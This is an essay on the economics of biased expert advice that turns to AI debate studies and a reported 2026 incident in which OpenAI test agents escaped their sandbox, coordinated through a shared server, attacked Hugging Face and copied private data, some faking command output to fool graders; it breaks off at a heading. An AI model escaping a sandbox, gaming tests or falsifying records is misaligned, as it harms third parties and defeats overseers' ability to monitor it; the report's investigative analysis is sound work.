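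An opponent whose lies are costly enough would bring her close to the right decision every time, removing most of this gain. The loss is tiny compared with the total of about 1.55. It also depends on the supporter caring much more than the opponent. If the opponent cares at least as much, a licence for an unsafe plant lowers the total as well as her payoff, and an opponent whose lies are costly enough raises both. Whether the total is the right measure depends on what the sources' payoffs represent. A supporter's profit might reflect a real benefit to the public or money taken from someone else.

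### Why one investigator won't search both sides

Experts often have to find the facts first, and searching takes effort that the decision-maker can't observe. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, use this to explain why courts and governments hire people to argue for one side. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate and extend the model.

Suppose a government is choosing between a new road, a new railway and the status quo. There may be evidence for the road and, separately, evidence for the railway. Searching for either costs K and succeeds with probability 0.4. If there is evidence for only one project, the government chooses that project. If there is evidence for both or neither, it keeps the status quo. An outsider can easily verify the government's decision but not the quality of the evidence, so the government can promise payments that depend only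 on the decision.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a road, a railway or neither. If it hires one investigator, it has to pay him when something gets built, since he could earn a reward for the status quo by doing nothing. But once he has found evidence for the road, he has no reason to look into the railway, because evidence for the railway could only cancel what he has and lose him his reward.

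Even if he has to decide on both searches in advance, the second adds little to his chance of a reward. Searching one side leads to a new project 40% of the time, and searching both sides leads to one 48% of the time. To make him do the second search, the government must offer a reward of 12.5K. It then pays 6K on average for work that costs him 2K. If each search succeeded half the time or more, the second wouldn't raise his chance of a reward, and no reward would be large enough to make him do it.

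The government can solve the problem by hiring two advocates and paying one only if it builds the road and the other only if it builds the railway. Each is paid with probability 0.24 if he searches, because he must succeed and the other must fail, and is never paid if he doesn't search. A reward of about 4.17K is enough to make each advocate search, and the government pays 2K in total on average, which equals the cost of the two searches.

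*Partisan Advocates* adds that biased people are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially as advocates. This makes sense because its agents already care which decision is made, and someone who wants the railway needs less money to look for evidence in its favour.

The drawback is that advocates can hide what they find. Beniers and colleagues assume that nobody can, and in their model an advocate looks only for evidence he wants to show. In practice, the road's advocate may come across proof of the railway's merits while studying traffic, and he will keep it to himself. The government then learns of it only if the railway's advocate finds it too. If evidence exists half the time and a search finds existing evidence four times out of five (which gives the 0.4 above), the railway's advocate will miss it in one such case out of five, and it will stay hidden. But a single investigator who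 is paid for a new project would be no better, because if he found evidence for both he would hide one piece to collect his reward.

Timing causes a further problem when both advocates search over two periods. If evidence for the road turns up in the first period, the railway's advocate can no longer get the railway built. At best, he can bring the government back to the status quo, so he stops searching unless it pays him for that. If it does, he can sometimes collect the payment without doing any work. Beniers and colleagues show that the government can avoid this waste by having one advocate search first and setting the other's reward after seeing the result. The second advocate earns 2.5K for restoring the status quo if the first found evidence, and 2.5K for getting his own project built if not. They compare this to budgeting in most European countries, where spending ministries first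 make the case for more money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Searching in turn either delays the decision or leaves less time to search each side.

### Experts who leave the search to others

Many experts aren't paid by the decision-maker and search for evidence only because they care what she believes. Xu and Suen (2012) point out in *Investment in Concealable Information* that such an expert won't search at all if he has to reveal everything he finds. Suppose a hawk wants her to think that "yes" is as likely as possible, and she starts at 50%. A search costs him 0.13. It gives him a clue 80% of the time, and the clue is right 70% of the time. If he must publish the clue, she moves to 70% or 30% with equal chances. Her average belief is still 50%, so he expects no gain to offset the cost of searching.

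If he can hide a bad clue, he has a reason to search. When she expects him to search and he shows her nothing, she suspects a bad clue and drops to about 37%. Without searching he would always be at 37%. By searching he gets 50% on average, a gain of about 0.133, which just covers the cost. (There is also an equilibrium in which she expects no search and he makes none.)

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, show that adding experts makes each of them search less, whether they are allies or opponents. Suppose a second source will reveal the true answer 5% of the time. The hawk gains from searching only when he finds a good clue, and in those cases the truth is probably on his side, so the second source might have revealed it anyway. His gain from searching falls to about 0.127, which is less than the cost, so he stops. The second source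 is too weak to make up for the lost search, and the decision-maker's expected loss rises from 0.223 to 0.238.

This resembles free-riding, except that the second source could just as well be a dove, as with costly disclosure. The result again holds only if the experts' payoffs rise or fall in proportion to her belief. It also runs counter to the result about advocates above, though those advocates search for a reward that the government can adjust, while these experts gain only through her belief.

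### Paying for accuracy when the expert has a stake

If the decision-maker eventually learns the truth, she can pay experts for being right. A formula that sets the payment by comparing a forecast with the outcome is called a scoring rule. Suppose an expert expects the outcome x and reports r. On top of a fixed fee he receives −k(x − r)², but he also has an outside stake and loses s for every unit by which his report goes up. His payoff is

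−k(x − r)² − sr

Raising r slightly changes this at the rate 2k(x − r) − s. He does best where the rate is zero, which gives

r = x − s/(2k)

The report falls short by s/(2k). With k = 100 and s = 10, the expert reports 0.05 too little. The shortfall is the same if the outcome is uncertain and x is the average outcome he expects.

If she knows his stake, this does no harm, because she can add 0.05 to whatever he reports. In the standard example, by contrast, the hawk exaggerated more each time she corrected for his exaggeration, and the two never settled. Even a small payment for accuracy stops this. If his bias is b and he also loses k(θ − r)² for a false report, they settle where he exaggerates by b/k and she subtracts the same amount. With a bias of 1/12 and a payment of only k = 1/10, he exaggerates by 0.83 and she still learns the state exactly, provided the state can be any number.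 On a bounded scale, this fails near the ends. In the lowest state, for example, he has no reason to exaggerate because she will choose 0 anyway.

The main difficulty is that she may not know his stake. If it is equally likely to be 0 or 10, she can add 0.025 to his forecast and be wrong by 0.025 either way. A larger k reduces the error but makes his pay depend more on luck. If his forecasts have a standard error of 0.1 even when he does his best, he loses kσ² on average, which is 1 when k is 100 and 10 when k is 1,000. She has to cover that loss in his fee. She could instead look for experts without a stake, as with independently paid auditors.

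### When the advice decides which forecast counts

Scoring is harder if the decision-maker acts on the forecasts, because she sees only the outcome of the option she chose. Suppose an expert with no stake believes that treatment A would succeed 60% of the time and treatment B 10% of the time. The decision-maker will choose the treatment with the higher forecast and score that forecast, with k = 100. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

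If the expert is honest, she chooses A. Its result is hard to predict, so he loses 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 on average. If he says that A would succeed only 5% of the time and forecasts B honestly, she chooses B, and he loses only 9 on average because B's result is easy to predict. Because she never tries A, nobody scores his lie about it. He has recommended the much worse treatment purely to improve his score, and an expert who was also paid to promote B could lie about A just as freely.

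She can fix this by sometimes choosing the treatment that looks worse. Suppose she does so 5% of the time and multiplies the penalty by 20 in those cases. When she chooses the better-looking treatment, she divides the penalty by 0.95. Each forecast then counts equally on average, whichever treatment looks better, so an expert without a stake does best to report both forecasts honestly. But she has to commit to giving some patients the treatment she thinks is worse, and the penalties in those cases are very large.

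An expert with an outside stake may still lie when the options are close, as happened with the supporter and the opponent of the plant. In this example, the least costly way to make B look as good as A is to report 35% for both, which costs the expert 12.5. If the true figures were 60% and 50%, reporting 55% for both would cost him only 0.5. When the options are this close, the decision maker also loses least by choosing the wrong one.

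### Manipulators in prediction markets

A prediction market pays for accuracy without scoring anyone directly. Traders buy and sell a claim that pays out if some event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. A trader who wants to influence a decision may buy at a loss to push the price up.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a trader who wants to push the price toward a target that the other traders don't know exactly. They expect the push and allow for it, so his average target has no effect, and only the unpredictable part of his trading remains. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes manipulators as in essence noise traders, whose trades are unrelated to what the claim is worth. Informed traders profit from trading against noise traders, so a manipulator attracts more informed traders.

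The basic model that Hanson and Oprea adapt shows how this can improve the price. A dealer sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at his best estimate of the claim's value. If there are n informed traders who know the value, the error that remains in the price has a variance of 1/(n + 1) times the variance of the value. This doesn't depend on the amount of noise, because informed traders trade more when there is more noise to hide behind. Each one's profit is

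σᵥσᵤ/((n + 1)√n)

where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the value and σᵤ that of the noise. Let both be 1, and suppose it costs 0.21 to become informed. Two traders will do so, since each earns about 0.236 and a third would bring that down to 0.144. If a manipulator doubles the noise, three traders can cover the cost, and the error variance falls from a third of the value's variance to a quarter.

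The argument requires informed traders with enough money to trade against the manipulator, and people who could become informed if it paid. A small market on a specialised question may have neither. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, use laboratory evidence to challenge the view that these markets withstand manipulation.

### Paying experts when nobody learns the truth

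Some questions never have an observable outcome against which to score a forecast. The decision-maker can still pay experts according to how well their reports fit together, as peer prediction and several other methods do. Outside stakes are a serious problem for the simplest version, which pays for agreement. Suppose two experts each lose 100(r₁ − r₂)² when their reports differ, and each gains 10 per unit increase in their own report. Each then wants to report 0.05 more than the other, and both end up at the top of the scale. If one gains and the other loses from a higher report, they settle on reports 0.05 apart, but these can be anywhere on the scale, whatever the truth is. Payment for agreement gives the experts no reason to stay near the truth unless they already expect each other to.

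Even experts with no stake in the answer may fail to combine what they know, as *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) shows. Suppose that exactly one of three equally likely explanations, H, A and B, is true. One expert knows that A is false and another knows that B is false. Together they could prove H, but each alone puts it at ½. If they announce only these probabilities and revise them after hearing each other, the result depends on what each assumes the other knows. They become certain of H if they assume that they have ruled out different explanations, stay at ½ if they assume that they have ruled out the same one, and reach about 0.69 with one set of beliefs in between.

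Osipov and Osipov therefore combine a play-money market with a chat. When the market closes, a random draw settles it as "true" with a probability equal to the final price. A share in H is worth the final price on average, whether or not anyone finds out if H is true. The first expert can buy at 1/3, explain in the chat why A is false, and see the price rise to 1/2. The second can then buy at 1/2 and explain why B is false, which raises the price to 1. Each expert profits by sharing a convincing argument after buying, and the decision-maker gets the arguments as well as the final price.

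They argue that such a market can easily reach an equilibrium in which people share what they know and trade as if the truth would settle it. But the final price settles the market, so traders who all expected it to close at 0.9 would be right to pay up to 0.9 whatever the facts were. The scheme is meant for a large group of unconnected experts. Traders who shared an interest in H could coordinate on a high price without losing money, whereas they would lose money if the truth settled the market.

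### Telling an expert from a quack

An expert's reward may also be that people choose to listen to him. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, where a judge chooses between an expert and a quack, this reward is enough to make the expert tell the truth. If the judge's own reading is off by at most e on the scale from −1 to 1, the quack's random guess fits it with probability e − e²/3, and she then chooses correctly half the time. She therefore picks the expert about 95% of the time if e is 0.1, 79% if it is 0.5, and 67% if it is 1.

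The judge can't improve on this by committing to a rule in advance or by arranging a longer debate. Once the expert is telling the truth, she and the quack are in a game of pure conflict, because she succeeds exactly when he fails. In such a game, she gains nothing by announcing her strategy first.

Results were more pessimistic in earlier models of reputation, where an expert wants people to think him competent and so shades his report towards what they already believe. Hörner and Onuchic attribute the difference to the judge's freedom to choose between the speakers. She favours the more extreme claim only when she thinks either speaker equally likely to be the expert, so doing this doesn't make her worse off. She couldn't do it if the reward were simply her opinion of each speaker.

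If some states are more likely than others, the quack may avoid the most extreme claims and stay closer to what the judge would find plausible, rather than guess evenly across the scale. The expert still tells the truth. But neither speaker in this model cares what the judge does with the answer, so we can't conclude from it that she could trust an expert who was also a hawk.

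## What laboratory experiments find

The theory assumes that a decision-maker can work out exactly what each report implies, and that the experts know she will. Economists test this by paying students to play the game. In a typical round, a computer picks the state and shows it to the experts, they send reports, and the decision-maker chooses. Each player earns more the closer the decision is to his or her assigned target.

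The first experiments, which had a single expert, found that experts lie less, and decision-makers trust them more, than in the most informative equilibrium. Economists call this overcommunication. Because a decision-maker with one expert already does better than the theory predicts, a second expert has less to add.

### A hawk and a dove

Battaglini and colleagues tested Gilligan and Krehbiel's model of congressional committees. Some groups had two experts with equally strong, opposite biases, and others had only one expert. In theory, the second expert should help a lot. With biases of 0.1, for example, the decision-maker should lose 0.031 with one expert and 0.005 with two, even in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, which isn't the best one available.

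Adding a second expert made no significant difference in the experiment, whether the biases were small or large. Battaglini and colleagues attributed this to a "confusion effect". People who heard only one recommendation tended to follow it. Because recommendations rose and fell with the state, this kept them from making the worst mistakes. Those who heard two conflicting recommendations tended to ignore both. Gilligan and Krehbiel had assumed a similar response to disagreement, but in the experiment it happened routinely.

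The results are also evidence about which equilibrium to expect. In Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, a decision-maker who is free to choose learns everything for any bias up to ¼, so a larger bias within that range shouldn't hurt her. In the experiment it did, as Gilligan and Krehbiel predicted. But the results didn't support their case for restricting her choice. Experts conveyed no more information under the closed rule than under the open rule, and the decision-maker earned more under the open rule, at least when the biases were small.

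Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, made lying costly. They recruited 192 students at the University of Trento for 30 rounds. The state was a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and the decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive ("black") or negative ("red"). One source always wanted her to say black and the other wanted red. A source earned 800 points if she chose its color and lost 25/3 points for each unit of exaggeration, so exaggerating by more than 96 units would lose more points than it could earn.

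A decision-maker could have avoided every mistake, with one source or two, by saying black only when the first source reported at least 96. But decision-makers who heard only that source said black after about four in five of his positive reports. The table compares their mistakes with those in equilibria where some lies succeed, based on the payoffs that Albertazzi and colleagues calculate.

| | Mistakes in these equilibria | Mistakes in the experiment |
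|---|---|---|
| One source | 47% | 27.8% |
| Two opposed sources | 38% | 26.0% |

Decision-makers did better than these equilibria predict in both cases, but most of the predicted gain from adding a second source did not occur. When both sources reported the same colour, the decision-maker almost always believed them. When each reported his own colour, she chose red 51% of the time. Albertazzi and colleagues suggest that she disregarded the conflicting reports, although carefully comparing the sizes of the two claims could also lead her to choose each colour about half the time. The two sources together spent about twice as much on lies as the single source, so total welfare fell.

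Competition also didn't help in an experiment that Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter (2022) report in *Trust Me*. The experts were sellers who each knew the quality of their own product, so the buyer couldn't check one report against another. Sellers lied far more when they had a competitor, and buyers failed to see through the lies.

Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, studied two experts whose biases were private. The experts consistently exaggerated, and did so more over successive rounds, until communication broke down. Models of people who reason only a few steps ahead, or who learn from what others have done, explained only part of this. According to Battaglini and colleagues, the decision-makers averaged the two reports, which encourages exaggeration, as it did in the example of the hawk and the dove. Albertazzi and colleagues describe the outcome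 as close to full revelation, which is hard to reconcile with Minozzi and Woon's account.

Letting the experts speak in turn doesn't seem to help either. Albertazzi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Minozzi and Woon in which experts took turns, and decision-makers again learned no more from two than from one. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Sheth in which competition did help. Its experts could withhold the truth but couldn't misstate it. When they had competitors, they disclosed significantly more, though still not everything, and the decision-makers were better off.

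### A separate question for each expert

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested Battaglini's construction for questions with two dimensions. In their experiment, 492 students at National Taiwan University each played 50 rounds of one of eight versions of a simple game. There were four equally likely states, each combining left or right with up or down, and the decision-maker had to pick which of four decisions matched the state. In the fully revealing equilibrium, the first expert tells her whether the state is left or right, and the second tells her whether it is up or down.

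In one version, honesty requires each expert to trust the other. Suppose the state is left and down. The first expert would earn these amounts:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 15 | 60 |
| Down | 20 | 0 |

If the second expert truthfully says "down", the first does best by truthfully saying "left", which earns him 20. But if the second says "up", the first would earn 60 by saying "right". So he tells the truth only if he thinks the second expert is honest at least 9 times out of 13 (about 69%). The second expert has the same problem in another state. In a different version of the game, each expert prefers to tell the truth on his own question whatever the other says.

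The next table shows how often decision-makers chose correctly in the last 30 rounds. "Partly aligned" means that each expert has one state in which he needs to trust the other.

| Experts | Interests | What each expert can report | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Partly aligned | Any of the four decisions | 39% |
| Two | Partly aligned | Any of the four decisions | 48% |
| One | Fully aligned on his own question | Any of the four decisions | 45% |
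| Two | Fully aligned on their own questions | Any of the four decisions | 73% |
| Two | Partly aligned | Only the answer to his own question | 84% |

Adding a second expert significantly increased the share of correct decisions in both comparisons. The theory predicts 50% correct decisions with one expert and 100% with two. But when interests were only partly aligned, the share with two experts was slightly below the 50% predicted for one.

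Most problems arose in states where one expert needed to trust the other. When the experts could report any of the four decisions, they answered their own question truthfully in only 33% to 43% of these cases. Most often they recommended the decision they wanted. Decision-makers were unsure how to interpret the resulting contradictions, and their choices sometimes rewarded lying.

Limiting each expert to his own question removed the contradictions. The experts were then honest at least 79% of the time even in the difficult states, and decision-makers combined their answers as the theory predicts at least 91% of the time. In another version, the first expert's question was which diagonal of the two-by-two grid the state lay on. Using this much less natural question made no significant difference.

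Lai and colleagues then removed the state that was right and down, while still limiting each expert to his own question. If the first expert said "right" and the second said "down", at least one of them must have lied. For full revelation to be an equilibrium, the decision-maker has to choose left and up at least 80% of the time when this happens. She would have to believe that both had lied, as in the earlier example with the hawk and the dove.

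Decision-makers chose left and up only 21% of the time. They usually believed one expert and not the other. If they believed the liar, he got the decision he wanted most, and if they believed the honest expert, the liar earned as much as he would have by telling the truth. In the states where lying was tempting, the first expert's honesty fell from 89% to 40%. The second's fell from 79% to 41%, though that drop isn't statistically significant because of one unusual session. Correct decisions fell from 84% to 67%, even though guessing is easier with three states than with four. This is good evidence that the objection to implausible beliefs matters in practice, because people didn't hold the beliefs the equilibrium requires and experts took advantage of that.

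### Exaggeration and rules of thumb

In *Communication with multiple senders: An experiment*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested the same construction with many more possible states. The state was a pair of points, one on each of two circles marked in degrees, which gave 129,600 possibilities. A circle has no ends, so the experts' reports can never point to a state outside the range. The 249 students played each role for five rounds, then spent five more as decision-makers. A perfect decision paid $20, and each 45 degrees of error reduced the payment by $8, down to a minimum of $5.

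The three main treatments differed in the directions of the experts' biases. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement over babbling the decision-makers achieved in the final five rounds.

| First expert's bias on the two circles | Second expert's bias | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0° and 60° | 60° and 0° | 77% |
| −30° and 50° | 50° and 30° | 56% |
| −45° and 45° | 45° and 45° | 39% |

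The first row shows the case of the general and the admiral, where each expert is unbiased about one of the two questions. Decision-makers found the exact state in 58 of 240 choices. In the other two treatments they found it in 1 of 665 choices, although full revelation is theoretically possible in all three.

The experts' behavior was largely consistent with the theory. On average, they overstated the truth by roughly their own bias, in effect asking for the outcome they wanted. They mostly exaggerated in the direction of that bias, though less consistently in the second and third treatments. A decision-maker who knows those directions can still work out the true state.

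Suppose the experts have the biases in the last row and the state is 100° on both circles. The first expert exaggerates by exactly his bias and reports 55° and 145°. The second exaggerates by twice his bias and reports 190° on both. The midpoints are 122.5° and 167.5°. On the second circle both experts exaggerate upwards, so the midpoint is too high by half the sum of their exaggerations. She can't work out that sum from the reports on the second circle, but it equals the gap of 135° on the first, where the experts exaggerate in opposite directions. She should therefore subtract 67.5° from the second circle's midpoint, which gives 100°. The gap of 45° on the second circle is how much more the second expert exaggerates than the first. Subtracting half of it, 22.5°, from the first circle's midpoint also gives 100°.

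Vespa and Wilson found no sign that people did this. Participants treated the circles as two separate problems and used a simple rule for each. If the experts' biases were opposed, most people averaged the reports, usually giving more weight to the less biased expert. If both experts were biased in the same direction, most people took the lower report and subtracted a fixed amount, often about the size of the smaller bias. In the example, this would give 122.5° on the first circle and 100° on the second.

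These rules work perfectly when each question has one unbiased expert, because a weighted average then puts all the weight on that expert. Even then, only about half of the participants relied entirely on the unbiased expert. Others leaned towards weighting both experts equally, although they knew that one of them had no reason to lie about that question.

Decision-makers did poorly in the last treatment only partly because they ignored the other circle. They achieved 39% of the possible gain, while the best simple rule that ignores the other circle would have achieved 59% and using both circles together would have achieved 72%. They therefore lost more by applying simple rules badly than by failing to use better ones. Some of this loss came from the circular shape. When two experts exaggerate a lot in opposite directions, their reports can end up closer together on the far side of the circle.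 Decision-makers chose a point on that side in 28% of cases, a mistake that is impossible when the decision is about a budget.

Vespa and Wilson suggest that whoever controls the terms of a debate should try to frame it so that each question has an unbiased expert. The results of Lai and colleagues support this approach, and indicate that it also helps to stop experts from commenting on questions where they are biased. Both measures require the organiser to know which expert can be trusted on which question.

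### AI systems as debaters

AI researchers have run a related test called debate, in which two language models argue for different answers in front of a less informed judge. They compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Judges that were weaker language models were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without help. Judges also did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer.

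Each debater wants its own answer to win, whether or not it is correct, so in a cheap-talk model the judge would learn nothing, as with two opposed extremists. But these debaters could quote the text, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. The experiment is therefore closer to the models in which experts can withhold evidence but not forge it, and those are the models in which opposition between experts helps most.

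*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. It also beat having the judge answer alone on tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

The comparison with consultancy makes debate look better than it should, because the researchers chose the consultant's answer at random. The judge could therefore learn nothing from which answer the consultant defended. In a fairer test, Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, and debate still convinced judges of a wrong answer less often than consultancy did.

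In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people who already held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims more accurately after hearing two opposed AI advisers than after hearing one. However, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates written by people didn't help others answer hard reading questions.

The models in the 2024 studies are far weaker than current ones, so the exact percentages may no longer hold. A more capable debater might be better at both exposing and defending false answers.

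### Stakes, repeated dealings and research

In these experiments, adding a second, opposed expert helped when each expert had a question on which the decision-maker could trust him, or when she could check some of what the experts showed her. It didn't reliably help when a hawk and a dove contradicted each other about one number. In the experiments by Lai, Vespa and their colleagues, many decision-makers responded as a fully revealing equilibrium requires when they only had to believe each expert on his own question, but few did when the equilibrium required more.

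The stakes were small, with participants earning about $28 on average in Taiwan and €12 in Trento. A common explanation for overcommunication is that people dislike lying, but this may matter less when an expert's career or company depends on the decision. In an earlier experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2013), experts exaggerated more in the early rounds when the instructions used political language. Professional advisers may therefore exaggerate more than students. Professional decision-makers may also be better at allowing for exaggeration, although in Vespa and Wilson's hardest treatment, playing the decision-maker for 15 final rounds instead of five made little difference.

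In the experiments by Lai, Vespa, Albertazzi and their colleagues, the computer also formed new, anonymous groups every round, so experts couldn't build a reputation for honesty or trade favours with each other over time. Repeated dealings could therefore make advice better or worse than it was in these experiments.

The experts were also given their information instead of having to find it. The state appeared on their screens, and Khan's debaters had the text in front of them. These experiments therefore can't show whether opposition makes experts search harder, as it does for the government's two advocates, or leads them to leave the work to someone else.

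## AI developers, critics and regulators as experts with a stake

In a laboratory, the experimenter announces who decides, who knows the state and how far each expert's target lies from the decision-maker's, but nobody does this when a government wants to know how dangerous an AI system is. The decision-maker might be a legislature writing a law, a licensing body ruling on one product, a company's board setting a release date, or a member of the public choosing whether to use the system. The state is roughly how much restriction the danger warrants. Events in 2026 only loosely fit a picture in which AI developers are experts who want less restriction than that and their critics are experts who want more.

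A regulator can be either a listener or an expert with a stake. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a listener while he decides whether a company has broken the law, and much of what he needs is in the company's own files. Once he sues, he becomes an expert with a stake, and the judge is the listener. He has now sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he counts 80 incidents that show a "loss of control" and accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety. The judge has to allow for his stake when she weighs that count. Other officials lean the other way. The Trump administration has promoted outside reviews as a way to advance AI safely without slowing it down, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, so it may prefer reviews that find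 little wrong.

### What each side knows, wants and risks

Developers know the most about their AI systems because they have the systems themselves, the training records, the logs of what the systems did and the security alerts they set off. They also want to sell the systems and keep their methods from competitors. A developer that makes a false statement can lose customers or face a lawsuit, especially if somebody else has evidence against it. But telling the truth can also hurt a developer, because admitting a failure may help a prosecutor. Theoretical models in which disclosure can harm the expert therefore describe developers better than those in which it carries no penalty.

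A developer can gain by playing up danger as well as by playing it down. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a summit in Dublin that companies put their security at risk by using Chinese AI models, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*. She may be right, but OpenAI sells competing models and gains if listeners rate that risk higher.

Developers also report their own failures, though sometimes late. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, has disclosed incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 28 September OpenAI apologised for its models entering Australian government websites without permission during training in June. It acknowledged that it should have told the authorities earlier, and the list of affected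 bodies later grew from four to five.

Critics usually know only what they can find by testing released models, or what developers let them see. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has documented dozens of incidents across all the major developers. It wants companies to log such incidents and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the worst. METR does this kind of investigation, so it has a stake in the proposal, however sensible it is.

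Critics lose credibility when they raise false alarms, and those who need a developer's cooperation have a further reason for restraint. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) acknowledge this further reason in a footnote to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and the three worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They write that these concerns affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A decision-maker who assumed that every critic exaggerates could therefore correct the report's findings in the wrong direction.

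### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill. The models worked as agents, with each copy using software tools to carry out a long task by itself. In the test, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to obtain a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agent off the internet and away from other agents.

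About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a server they all used for installing software. Agents also reached the internet through that server. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran their own commands on its production machines and copied private data.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken in. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July but saw no connection. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already found two of them in its own investigation and replaced them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. It is also a rare case of cross-checking outside a theoretical model, since each company knew only part of what had happened and the credentials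 both had found connected their accounts. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline later that month. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a joint 91-page analysis, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes. The table compares the three accounts.

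| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | About 17,600 actions recovered from the agents' logs on an outside machine | Its own logs, alerts, training records and staff | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | May to July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Who supplied the evidence | Its own investigators | Its own investigators | OpenAI, partly at the outsiders' request |
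| Main motive for the attack | To steal the test's solutions | To find or steal the solutions | To learn how the scoring program worked |

### Where the accounts differ

The reports agree on the main sequence of events. They also agree that an internal research model did most of the damage and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. Wijk and colleagues put the internal model's share of the agents at about 95% and GPT-5.6 Sol's at about 5%.

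They disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face's view, which Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes, was that the agents wanted to steal the solutions instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI describes the motive in the same way in its August report. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They already had the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. They were looking for a way to make a cheat look legitimate. (OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the calculated flags would apparently have passed.)

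The agreement between Hugging Face and OpenAI counts for less than their different interests would suggest, because Hugging Face had to infer the motive from what the agents did, and OpenAI had already told the public that its models were trying to solve the test. The explanation from Wijk and colleagues is more convincing because it accounts for why agents that had the answers kept going. It probably doesn't cover all 700 agents, since some also copied private files from a closely related test. The motive matters to anyone who relies on such tests, because an agent that fakes its working can also mislead an examiner who checks the working.

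Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face was the victim, so readers might have expected it to stress malice.

The accounts also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent had faked the result of a command. These fakes were small experiments. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI's wording is more reassuring, but both statements could be true if OpenAI was writing about other test runs, or if its monitors read different logs from the ones it gave the investigators. A reader outside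 the company can't tell whether either was the case.

Another difference is mostly one of definition. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40% are impossible. The creators counted tasks that an agent can't solve by exploiting the intended flaw, though it might still solve some of them through another flaw. Experts can therefore give different numbers without lying or misreading anything.

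Only OpenAI could report what had happened earlier, and much of it is embarrassing. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing this, and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared server, yet the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded such behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to rebuild a program broke into where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* called the finding about training the most uncomfortable one.

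These admissions deserve more trust than a reassuring statement from the same company, for the same reason that a hawk is more believable when he says the threat is small. They are also more telling than OpenAI's admission of the attack itself, which would have been risky to hide because Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. But no outsider is known to have held the training records, though OpenAI may have expected a court to demand them.

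The report's good news about OpenAI's products comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, which found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to break into systems during the test. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, though they guessed that the filters OpenAI had turned off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Until someone else repeats the experiments, a decision-maker should discount OpenAI's figure more heavily than the admissions.

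### Who controlled the access

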